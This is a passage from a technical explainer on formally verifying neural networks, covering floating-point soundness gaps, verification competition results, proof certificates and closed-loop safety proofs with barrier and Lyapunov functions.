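A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 values, so √d is about 55, and a radius of 1.16 covers a box of about 5/255 if colour values run from 0 to 1. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so √d is 388, and the same radius covers only about 0.8/255, less than one colour step. Certifying a box of 8/255 on such a photograph would take a radius of about 12. At p = 0.99, this requires noise with a standard deviation of more than 5, five times the range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise an object through that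 much noise.

The certified accuracies of the two approaches are therefore comparable only if they use the same distance and radius. For example, a certificate for Euclidean radius 0.5 on ImageNet covers a box in which each pixel value can change by only a third of a colour step.

### Probabilistic bound propagation

Sampling can also tighten ordinary bound propagation. Marzari and colleagues describe PT-LiRPA, which adds probabilistic reasoning to linear bounds to put an upper limit on the probability that a policy chooses an unsafe action within an input set. Unlike smoothing, it does not change the network or assume a specific noise model.

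Any gain would come from tightening the limits l and u on each neuron's input, which grow loose in deep networks. A verifier can estimate tighter limits by running the network on random inputs from the set and observing the values. In the earlier two-stage network, linear bounds placed p + q between −2 and 4, although it never exceeds 2. Among 1,000 random inputs, the largest value would typically be about 1.9. Using that value as u lowers the upper limit on the network's output from 5 to just under 4.

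However, some inputs fall outside the estimated limits. Here, p + q exceeds 1.9 for one input in 1,600, so the new bound is not proven for those inputs. They all lie near the corner (1, 1), where the output reaches its maximum of 2. Sampling tends to miss such extreme cases, which are the ones an attacker looks for.

The same arithmetic as in smoothing bounds the share of inputs that exceed a sampled limit. If the limit is the largest of 1,000 samples, then with 99.9% confidence at most 0.7% of inputs exceed it. This guarantee covers only one limit on one neuron, and a network has thousands of neurons, so the verifier needs more samples or a wider safety margin for all the limits to hold together.

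The two kinds of statistical guarantee leave different risks. A smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong, but if it is right, no change within the radius can alter the decision. A probabilistic bound can be correct while some inputs in the set still violate the property. This may be acceptable for a robot whose sensor errors resemble the sampled inputs. But the bound offers little protection against an attacker who chooses the input, because even a tiny share of a box with thousands of dimensions contains an enormous number of images.

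Some competition tools also include statistical methods. NNV and n2v can use conformal inference, which sets output limits from sampled runs so that a new sample from the same distribution falls inside them with a chosen probability. SobolBox reports a property as proved when sampling and optimisation suggest that the outputs stay within safe limits, and its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". An "unsatisfiable" result from such a tool can therefore be a statistical estimate rather than a proof, so users need to know which method produced it.

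## Checking that the proof holds for the deployed program

Suppose a verifier reports that a network has a property, and an engineer then installs the network on a computer. The property holds there if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Is the verifier's mathematical method sound?
2. Does the verifier's code carry out that method correctly?
3. Does the deployed program compute the function that the verifier analysed?

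Published theorems settle the mathematics for bound propagation and for branch and bound. The other two questions depend on software and on how computers do arithmetic.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually run networks in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits for each number and rounds off the rest. Double precision, the 64-bit version, can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, but just above that only the even ones. The usual rounding rule therefore turns 2⁵³ + 1 into 2⁵³, and the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms:

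$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0, \qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1.$$

In single precision, the 32-bit format common in machine learning, the same thing happens at 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Smaller numbers lose digits too, so the order in which numbers are added often affects the last few digits of the sum.

A neuron may add hundreds of terms. Even ten numbers can be grouped and added in about 34 million ways, and the one used depends on the processor, the software library and how the work is divided among parallel units.

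Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this to distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact real-number output. It is practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed program can produce. The sum above shows that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. Suppose the verifier uses interval arithmetic, rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. If it adds in the first order, it places 2⁵³ + 1 between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, and the final result between 0 and 2. In the second order every step is exact, so it returns the single value 1. This is the true sum, but a program that adds in the first order outputs 0, which is outside the verifier's bounds.

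Running the verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because it would also return 1.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic can miss some of a program's outputs if the program may add numbers in any order. The same is true of zonotopes and CROWN, because for a sum of constants both reduce to interval arithmetic or a slightly wider version of it. A verifier could search for the orders that give the smallest and largest results, but simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first do not always find them. Szász and colleagues suspect that this search is NP-hard. They also built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested wrongly passed some of them.

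Networks trained in the usual way are also affected, at inputs where a proof only just succeeds. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) darkened images until the exact verifier MIPVerify could barely certify them. They then searched the certified boxes for images that the running network misclassified. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which combined 32 images from each of two datasets with five ways of computing the network's convolutions. The Winograd method, which computes convolutions faster but with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. MIPVerify's solver also uses floating point, so some of the failures may reflect errors in the verifier itself.

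### Margins, fixed orders and whole numbers

One remedy is to prove more than the property requires. If rounding can change each class score by at most E, the decision is safe whenever the exact scores satisfy

$$f_c(x) - f_j(x) > 2E \quad \text{for every other class } j.$$

The verifier doesn't have to find the worst order to calculate such an E. A standard result in numerical analysis says that adding n numbers in any order, with rounding to the nearest value, gives an error of at most about

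$$(n-1)\,u\,\bigl(|x_1| + \dots + |x_n|\bigr),$$

where u is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision and 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For the three numbers above, this limit is about 4, which easily covers the difference between 0 and 1. For 1,000 terms in single precision whose absolute values add up to 10, it is about 0.0006. But later layers multiply these errors by their own weights, so the verifier must carry them through the whole network, and the margin usually grows with depth.

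A guessed margin gives no guarantee. Jia and Rinard give the example of verifying robustness at a distance of 0.1 and then claiming it only for 0.09999. The network may amplify rounding errors by more than that difference. Loose bounds can leave some margin by accident. In their experiment, CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digit images and none of the darkened versions, whereas MIPVerify certified every image in both sets. A calculated margin also has to match the algorithm in use. The formula above applies to ordinary sums and would need changes for Winograd convolutions, which rearrange the calculation.

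Another remedy is to fix the order of addition. Szász and colleagues show that interval arithmetic is practically sound for a sum if the program always adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order and number format. The verifier must then reproduce every relevant detail of the deployment. Moving the network to a different processor or updating a library may change the order, and the proof would then no longer apply.

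Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the problem by storing every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, just as a price can be stored as a whole number of cents. Addition is then exact in any order unless the total grows too large to store. Multiplication can still require rounding, but the error has a known limit.

Jia and Rinard describe a related scheme that still uses floating-point hardware. Suppose every neuron's output is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁. Each exact weighted sum is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If the hardware's error is always less than half of s₀s₁, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum. For example, if s₀ and s₁ are both 0.01, the sums are multiples of 0.0001, and the scheme tolerates errors below 0.00005.

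Such a network needs coarse weights and outputs, and developers have to account for this when they train it. Coarse weights don't make a network easy to verify. In the 2026 competition, no tool proved any property of the traffic-sign classifiers, whose weights are almost all +1 or −1.

### Why a language model's answers vary at temperature zero

The order of addition also explains why a language-model server can return different texts for the same prompt at temperature zero, the setting that turns off all deliberate randomness. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a score for every possible next token, and at temperature zero the server always picks the token with the highest score, so identical scores would always produce identical text.

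But a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The graphics processor's routines, called kernels, may divide their sums differently for different batch sizes. The last digits of the scores then depend on how many other people are using the server. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one scores highest, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token. For any one user, the batch size is an unresolved choice, since the user neither controls it nor knows its probabilities.

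Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked a model with 235 billion parameters about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City.

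They then wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. On a smaller model, a test of 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved kernel for one operation reduced this to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than with the ordinary kernels.

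Reproducible output makes faults easier to investigate and gives a verifier a single order of operations to follow. It does not prove any property of the output, because a server can return the same false answer every time.

### Verifying the code itself

A verifier can also analyze the source code of the deployed program, where the number formats and the order of operations are explicit. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* introduces NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark that tests how well general software verifiers do this. It contains 912 C programs, from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

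An analysis that uses real numbers can miss the effects of rounding, even in a very small program. The activation function SoftSign divides x by 1 + |x|. For real numbers, its output never falls as x rises. In single precision, however, an input of 15 gives exactly 0.9375, while an input of about 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. The error arises when the computer adds 1. Representable numbers are farther apart above 16 than just below it, so the computer rounds the larger denominator up. The denominator then grows by more than the numerator, and the quotient falls.

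The benchmark's designers know the correct verdict for every program. For functions of one single-precision number, for instance, they can try all roughly four billion possible inputs. They ran eight leading verifiers with the settings that each tool's developers had chosen for the 2024 edition of SV-COMP, the main software verification competition. On average, a tool gave the correct verdict for 11% of the programs, a wrong verdict for 3%, and no definite answer for the rest, so about one in five definite verdicts was wrong.

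Mathematical functions such as tanh were one suspected cause, because C programs take them from a library whose exact behaviour varies between systems. Supplying the tools with explicit code for these functions made little difference. Most tools improved sharply between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark appeared. SV-COMP has included version 2.0 of the benchmark since its 2026 edition, but the effect so far has been more moderate.

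Even a correct proof about C code assumes that the compiler keeps the stated order of operations, but some settings that make programs faster allow the compiler to reorder sums.

### Borderline counterexamples

Rounding also makes it hard to judge a counterexample when the output is very close to the limit. For the same input, the verifier may compute an output that violates the property, while another program running the same network computes one that just satisfies it.

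Earlier editions of the neural network verification competition allowed a small tolerance on all of a query's constraints. As Ladner and colleagues explain, this changes the problem, because a property can be true as written and false once someone loosens its constraints. Two tools could then give opposite answers and both be right. The 2026 rules check the input exactly, with no tolerance. The organisers then run the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software and sort the result:

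| Output in the organisers' run | Points for the tool | Penalty for tools that claimed a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the query's conditions exactly | full | yes |
| Misses them by at most 0.0001 | full | no |
| Misses them by more | treated as incorrect | no |

The middle row still allows contradictory answers to earn points. For example, the two-neuron network has a true maximum of 2, so the claim that its output stays below 2.00005 is true, and a tool that proves it earns full points. A tool that submits the input (1, 1) as a counterexample also earns full points, because the output there is 2, only 0.00005 short of a violation.

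The published results appear to count at least one query as both proved and refuted. An adaptive cruise control benchmark in the extended track has 50 queries, but α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and PyRAT for 17 counterexamples, a total of 51.

Using the same software each time makes the organisers' decisions repeatable, but their run also uses floating-point arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline counterexample could be classified differently on another system.

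### Wrong verdicts from verifiers

The competition also gives some evidence about whether verifiers' code is correct. In the regular track, eight of the 13 tools returned verdicts that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample:

| Tool | Wrong or unsupported verdicts | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, mostly safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
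| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), three others (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | slanted digits (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | images of vehicles at a requested distance |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These totals combine false proofs with rejected counterexamples. A false proof can lead someone to deploy an unsafe network, whereas anyone can reject a bad counterexample by running the network on it. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug, since fixed, in the code that processes them before output.

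SuperSimple's 14 errors may come from rounding. For a solvable formula in the SAT ReLU benchmark, the network's first output can reach 1 but never exceed it. If rounding lowers the computed upper bound on that output from 1 to 0.9999999, the tool will wrongly conclude that the formula has no solution.

A tool can rank highly despite making such errors. NeuralSAT placed fourth with 94 penalties, partly because a tool's score on a benchmark can't fall below zero. It therefore lost no more than its points for safeNLP from the 86 penalties it received on that benchmark.

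False proofs may also be more common than the table suggests. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT, for example, claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries, while α,β-CROWN claimed 123. Nobody refuted any of ACT's claims, so all 200 count as correct. But the benchmark's designers had removed most queries for which an attack finds a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. The results can't show whether ACT was better than the other tools on these queries or whether some of its proofs were false.

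### SoundnessBench and a verifier written with AI

The α,β-CROWN developers created SoundnessBench to expose false proofs on difficult queries. They gave some of its queries counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. A verifier that reports such a query as proved is wrong, even if no other tool can find the counterexample. The 2026 version has 60 queries on two image-sized networks built from common operations, so that most tools can read them.

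The counterexamples were hidden well enough that SuperSimple, which relies on a standard attack, found none. α,β-CROWN found 45, Vibecheck 39, n2v 14 and PyRAT 7. Five tools claimed 14 proofs each. α,β-CROWN's only penalty in the regular track came from this benchmark, which its own team wrote.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak produced Vibecheck, which placed second overall, over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", which means that people describe the software they want and an AI system writes most of the code. Vibecheck combines established techniques, including zonotopes, α-CROWN-style slope optimisation and mixed-integer programming, with its own branch-and-bound procedure for graphics processors.

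The competition recorded no wrong verdict for Vibecheck in more than 3,000 regular-track answers. This is good evidence, but testing can miss errors, and the competition accepts proofs that nobody refutes. The same doubt applies to hand-written verifiers, several of which made errors in the same competition.

### Proofs that another program can check

A user doesn't have to trust a verifier's code if the verifier also outputs a proof certificate, a record of its proof steps that a much simpler program can check. When a property fails, a single counterexample is enough, but a certificate that the property holds has to cover every input.

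For a proof by case splitting, the certificate can list the cases and the arithmetic that closes each one. Here is such a certificate for the earlier three-case proof that y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) stays below 2.5 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1:

| Case | y is at most | Input limits to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron off | 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1 | 0.5 × (x₁ ≤ 1) and 0.5 × (−x₂ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
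| Both on | 2x₁ | 2 × (x₁ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| First on, second off | x₁ + x₂ | 1 × (x₁ ≤ 1) and 1 × (x₂ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |

The checker confirms that the three cases cover every possibility, that each formula in the second column is valid, and that the multiplied limits add up as stated. It can do this with exact fractions. By Farkas's lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, so every case that is truly closed has such a certificate.

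The verifier can use fast floating-point arithmetic to find the multipliers, which is the hard part. Any non-negative multipliers for the limits give a valid inequality, so a slightly inaccurate choice makes the bound weaker but not false. If the bound becomes too weak, the checker rejects the certificate, and the user knows the proof is incomplete.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues added certificates of this type to the verifier Marabou (*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, 2022). The original checker was written in C++, so it could also contain errors. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues therefore wrote another in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved that it accepts only valid certificates (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, 2025).

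Certificates can be long because they need an entry for every case. Certificates for Reluplex's proofs of ACAS Xu's Property 1 would need tens of thousands of entries per network. The competition does not yet require certificates, but Ladner and colleagues name them as a longer-term goal.

Such a certificate still concerns the network as a function on real numbers. To also cover the deployed program, the proved statement must either include a margin for the program's rounding errors or describe its arithmetic step by step.

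## Proving an agent safe over many steps

Suppose a car drives at 30 metres per second towards a stationary lorry, and its policy brakes fully whenever an obstacle is within 40 metres. A network verifier could prove that each individual decision follows this rule for every input, and the car would still crash. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 56 metres to stop, so braking at 40 metres is too late to prevent the collision.

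To rule out such a crash, a verifier has to follow the closed loop through time. Write x_t for the state at step t, π for the policy and f for the known dynamics of the environment. The next state is

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t), w_t), \qquad w_t \in W,$$

where w_t is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The set W limits its size, but within W it is an unresolved choice. From a set of starting states R₀, the reachable sets are

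$$R_{t+1} = \{\, f(x, \pi(x), w) : x \in R_t,\ w \in W \,\}.$$

The agent is safe for T steps if none of the sets R₀ to R_T contains an unsafe state. In continuous time, the verifier also has to check the states reached between decisions.

Some requirements have no time limit. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that must keep visiting two offices forever and never enter an occupied conference room. Reachable sets for a fixed number of steps can't prove either requirement.

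Computing the exact reachable sets is usually intractable (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*). Tools therefore compute an over-approximation of each set and use it as the starting set for the next step. The agent is safe if none of these larger sets contains an unsafe state.

### How a shrinking set appears to grow

If a system has the dynamics x′ = x + 0.1u, where x′ is the next state, and the agent follows the policy u = −x, every step multiplies x by 0.9. From a start between −1 and 1, the state is therefore within about 0.005 of zero after 50 steps.

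Interval arithmetic, however, only bounds x + 0.1u between −1.1 and 1.1, since x and u each lie between −1 and 1. It treats x and u as independent, so it allows x = 1 together with u = 1, although the policy would choose u = −1. The interval's width grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step, so after 50 steps it is about 117 times as wide as at the start.

Linear bounds avoid this by keeping u as a formula in x. Suppose the policy is a network, and a verifier proves that u stays within 0.05 of −x. Then

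$$0.9x - 0.005 \;\le\; x' \;\le\; 0.9x + 0.005.$$

After 50 steps, these bounds place the state within about 0.055 of zero. That is eleven times the true distance under the exact policy u = −x, but still small enough to be useful.

Taylor models can follow curved functions more closely. They represent each state variable as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that contains the remaining error. Suppose the next state is x + 0.1u, the policy is u = −sin x, and x lies between −1 and 1. In that range, sin x differs from x − x³/6 by at most 1/120, so the next state is 0.9x + x³/60 with an error of at most 0.0009. For the following step, the tool substitutes this polynomial into the dynamics again. To keep the polynomials short, tools move small high-order terms into the error interval, which loses some precision each time.

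Bounds can become too loose over many steps even if the tool computes the tightest possible box at each one. Suppose the possible starting states form a square, and the system rotates its state by 45 degrees per step. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original. If the tool passes that box to the next step, and does the same each time, the width grows by the same factor at every step. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide.

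A verifier can avoid these intermediate boxes by bounding several steps as one large function. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes the choice between bounding one step T times and bounding a single computation that contains T copies of the loop. For the rotation, eight copies combine into a function that returns its input, so linear bounds are exact. If the loop contains a neural network, the single computation has T times as many neurons as one step.

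Overestimating the set of reachable states at one step makes the next estimate looser, because a wider set makes more of the policy's neurons unstable and so loosens the bounds on its actions. To limit this, tools often split the starting set into smaller boxes and track each one separately.

### The cruise-control benchmark

A standard test for these tools concerns a car following another car that suddenly brakes. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe it along with the other tasks in that year's ARCH competition, which is for tools that verify systems changing continuously over time. The cars start in these ranges:

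| | Lead car | Following car |
|---|---|---|
| Position (metres) | 90 to 110 | 10 to 11 |
| Speed (metres per second) | 32 to 32.2 | 30 to 30.2 |
| Acceleration | 0 | 0 |

The lead car receives a command to brake at 2 metres per second squared. Every 0.1 seconds, a network with five layers of 20 neurons chooses the following car's acceleration, using its speed, the gap and the relative speed among its inputs. For 5 seconds, or 50 decisions, the gap must satisfy

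$$\text{gap} \ge 10 + 1.4 \times \text{speed of the following car}.$$

All four tools in the competition proved this property, taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds. But the property is easy to satisfy, because the gap starts at 79 metres or more and the lead car needs time to slow down. A car that ignored the lead car and held a speed of 30.2 metres per second would still have a gap of about 67 metres after 5 seconds, when the rule requires 52.3. It would break the rule between the sixth and seventh second, which the property doesn't cover.

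### What four tools proved in 2026

The four tools combine the techniques above differently. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which extend zonotopes with products of their symbols. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the environment. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models, but with zonotopes for the network. immrax combines CROWN with intervals and other shapes with flat sides. The organisers ran all four on the same hardware.

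In the table, times are in seconds, "open" means the tool reached no verdict on the full task, and a dash means it reported no result.

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.1 | proved, 0.5 |
| TORA (a cart with a rotating weight): stay in a box | 4 | proved, 9.0 | proved, 2.9 | – | proved, 65.6 |
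| TORA: reach a target, two controllers | 4 | proved, 2.4 and 4.7 | proved, 5.9 and 7.1 | proved, under 0.1 each | proved, 0.1 each |
| Unicycle | 4 | proved, 8.0 | proved, 10.5 | – | proved, 7.1 |
| VerticalCAS (aircraft), several cases | 3 | 3 proved, 5 refuted | 3 proved, 5 refuted | – | 2 proved, 2 refuted |
| Single pendulum | 2 | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.6 | refuted, under 0.1 | proved, 4.1 |
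| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | open | proved, 67 | – | proved, 825 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 4 | refuted, 5.6 | refuted, 1.2 | – | refuted, 0.4 |
| Airplane | 12 | refuted, 6.8 | refuted, 6.1 | – | refuted, 1.9 |
| Attitude control | 6 | proved, 5.2 | proved, 3.2 | unclear, 0.9 | proved, 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | – | open |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | open | – | – | open |
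| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | proved, 412 | proved, 135 | – | open |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22.5 | proved, 32.6 | proved, 7.6 |
| CartPole | 4 | smaller starting set only, 227 | open | – | – |

At least one tool settled every benchmark except docking and CartPole. To refute a property, CORA and JuliaReach enclose a run that violates it in a reachable set, because an ordinary simulation has numerical errors.

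CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, has only four state variables, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, making 500 decisions, ten times as many as in cruise control. CORA's proof starts from a set with 40% of the original width in each dimension, which is less than 3% of the original volume. CROWN-Reach's open entry, "Balancing", appears to be the same task.

In the docking task, a spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from its target. Sasaki and colleagues say attempts to prove this property failed because the limit is nonlinear. The set of states that CORA computes as reachable "explodes over time". The starting set also leaves little room for error, because in its worst corner the speed is 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403. With the range of starting velocities halved, JuliaReach proved the property in about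 7 seconds.

The quadrotor is the clearest example of how much computation splitting can take. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the property only from a starting set one hundredth as wide in each of the six dimensions that vary.

Verification time also depended heavily on how the controller was trained. On the navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained using whole sets of states.

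The immrax results are for a slightly different problem, because immrax assumes that the network updates its action continuously, while the other tools hold each action constant until the next decision. The single-pendulum controller fails with continuous updates but passes when each action is held constant, so a proof for one timing scheme doesn't carry over to the other. For attitude control, the immrax paper reports a refutation in its table but a proof in its text.

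The aircraft task, VerticalCAS, allows the pilot several accelerations after most advisories, and the property should hold for all of them. The tools simplified this by always using either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest together. For a starting climb rate of −22.5, the property holds with the first choice but fails with the second, so it is false as stated. Even a proof for the second choice at every step would not cover every sequence of accelerations, because a different acceleration at one step can change the network's later advisories.

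### What the ARCH benchmarks cover

Marzari and colleagues call the lack of standardised benchmarks for multi-step verification an open challenge. The ARCH competition's tasks partly meet that need. The 2026 competition was the eighth to include neural network controllers and reused the previous year's 12 benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered five tools. One of them, NNV, was not in the 2026 competition. The other four tools' verdicts barely changed, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some tasks.

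There is still no standard file format comparable to VNN-LIB. The organisers share the dynamics as program code and the properties as plain text, so each team has to translate them for its own tool.

The tasks are also narrow. Every controller is a feed-forward network with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and none takes camera images as input. The equations of motion are known. Apart from the pilot's choices in VerticalCAS, the only disturbance is a tiny one in the unicycle task. Sasaki and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as the training method for only two tasks, docking and navigation. Most of the other controllers learned by imitating an existing controller. Success on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the same methods could verify a large policy trained by trial and error in a poorly understood environment.

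### Barrier certificates

A reachable-set proof ends at its time limit. A barrier certificate has no time limit. It is a function B that separates the states the agent can reach from the unsafe ones, and it must meet three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
3. Whenever B(x) ≤ 0, the next state also has B ≤ 0, for every disturbance in W.

The agent starts where B ≤ 0 and by induction never leaves that region, so it never reaches an unsafe state. For example, suppose the earlier system has a disturbance w of at most 0.05 in magnitude, so that x′ = 0.9x + w, and any state beyond ±2 is unsafe. The function B(x) = |x| − 1 is a barrier certificate, because from any state within 1 of zero the next state is within 0.95 of zero. This one-step calculation proves that an agent starting within 1 of zero stays safe at every later step.

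Finding B is harder when some states are safe now but doomed later. In the car example, a state with a speed of 30 and a gap of 45 metres involves no collision yet, but the car can't stop in time. A certificate must therefore give this state a positive value. With speed v and gap d, a suitable choice is

$$B = \frac{v^2}{16} - d,$$

the stopping distance minus the gap. This works for a policy that brakes fully as soon as the gap falls to the stopping distance, if we ignore the delay between decisions. While the car brakes, the stopping distance and the gap shrink at the same rate, so B doesn't rise. It does not work for the original policy, which waits until the gap is 40 metres.

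### Lyapunov functions

Safety doesn't require the agent to get anywhere. To prove that a system settles at a target state x*, engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which behaves like a store of energy that keeps running down. Li and colleagues give the conditions for a system without disturbances, where g(x) is the next state:

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ V(g(x)) < V(x) \quad \text{for every other } x.$$

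For x′ = 0.9x, the function V(x) = x² works, since each step multiplies it by 0.81.

These conditions usually hold only in a region around the target, and a step that reduces V may still leave that region. Suppose V = x² + 100y² decreases at every state in the square where x and y lie between −2 and 2. A step from (1.9, 1) to (2.5, 0.5) would reduce V from about 104 to 31, but the new state lies outside the square, where nobody has checked the conditions. The solution is to make claims only about a sublevel set, which contains all states with V(x) ≤ ρ for some number ρ. If ρ is below 4, the sublevel set lies inside the square, and a step that reduces V can't leave the set.

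Verifiers work on boxes, however. Proving the decrease over a whole box would often fail even when a valid certificate exists, because the condition may be false in the corners. Li and colleagues therefore restrict the claim to the sublevel set inside the box. In discrete time, the verifier can check that every x in the box satisfies

$$V(x) > \rho \quad\text{or}\quad \bigl(V(g(x)) < V(x) \ \text{ and } \ g(x) \text{ is in the box}\bigr).$$

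### Learning a certificate and checking it

For simple systems, a person can often write down V or B. For a neural policy, a common approach is to train another network as the certificate. The certificate's design can guarantee some of the conditions. For example, for any network φ, the function V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + 0.01‖x − x*‖ is zero at the target x* and positive everywhere else. Training then only has to make V decrease along the system's trajectories.

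The training loss penalises sampled states at which the candidate certificate V fails to decrease. When few violations remain, a verifier searches the whole region for a counterexample. If it finds one, the developer adds it to the training data and resumes training, which can change the policy as well as the certificate. The developer can instead use certified training on boxes of states. Neither method is certain to find a certificate, and a sound verifier still has to check any candidate.

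For that check, α,β-CROWN combines the policy, the dynamics and V into one function, V(x) − V(g(x)), and tries to prove it is positive. It splits the region into boxes as needed, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of them at once.

Splitting can't extend the proof all the way to the target, x = 0. For V = x² and x′ = 0.9x, interval arithmetic proves the decrease on a box from a to b only if a is greater than 0.9b. Starting from 1, each box must therefore be about 10% smaller than the last. About 66 boxes cover the range from 1 down to 0.001, but no finite number reaches zero. Linear bounds allow larger boxes but still leave some slack, and the decrease shrinks to zero at the target.

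Li and colleagues deal with this by allowing a small tolerance. Their example code requires V to fall by 10% per step, with a tolerance of 0.000001. With V = x², this proves that the state eventually comes within about 0.003 of zero, but not that it converges to zero.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) instead excludes a set of states from the check and uses information about how sharply the function can curve. Let Φ be the quantity that must stay non-negative, c the centre of a box whose points are all within distance r of c, and H a limit on Φ's second derivatives. Then every x in the box satisfies

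$$\Phi(x) \ge \Phi(c) - \|\nabla\Phi(c)\|\,r - \tfrac{1}{2}Hr^2.$$

Halving the width of each box reduces the last term by a factor of four, so the bound tightens quickly as the boxes shrink. But dividing each state variable into ten pieces gives a million boxes for six variables and a trillion for twelve.

The certificates in the neural network verification competition are correspondingly small. Besides the *cersyve* certificates, Ladner and colleagues include LSNC-ReLU, a learned controller and Lyapunov function V for a quadrotor moving in two dimensions. Each query is to verify stability in a ring where V lies between two values. The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so a proof does not cover the equations themselves.

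A certificate replaces many steps of bounding with one step over a whole region, so errors no longer accumulate. But someone has to find the certificate, and a failed search doesn't show that the agent is unsafe. Marzari and colleagues conclude that learned certificates shift the burden of verification without removing it. Some other versions bound the probability of failure when disturbances are random, and others override the policy at run time to keep B from becoming positive.

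### Policies with memory

So far, the policy's action has depended only on the current state. An agent that can't observe everything may need to remember what it saw earlier. A recurrent network does this with a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at each step and uses at the next. The same observation can then lead to different actions, so the verifier has to include the hidden state in the state of the closed loop.

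Marzari and colleagues point out that only some hidden states can result from a real history, but a simple over-approximation also contains impossible ones, which may produce spurious counterexamples. For example, the property for the car in a cross-wind covers every pair of current and previous readings on the road, including pairs in which the car crosses the full width of the road in one step. The network has to respond correctly to these impossible pairs to pass.

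One way to verify a recurrent network is to unroll it into a feed-forward network with a copy for each time step, but the unrolled network soon becomes very large. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) avoid unrolling by using hybrid zonotopes, which are zonotopes with additional on-off variables. Their method computes the exact reachable sets of a recurrent ReLU network. It also works backwards from a set of unsafe states to find every starting state that leads there.

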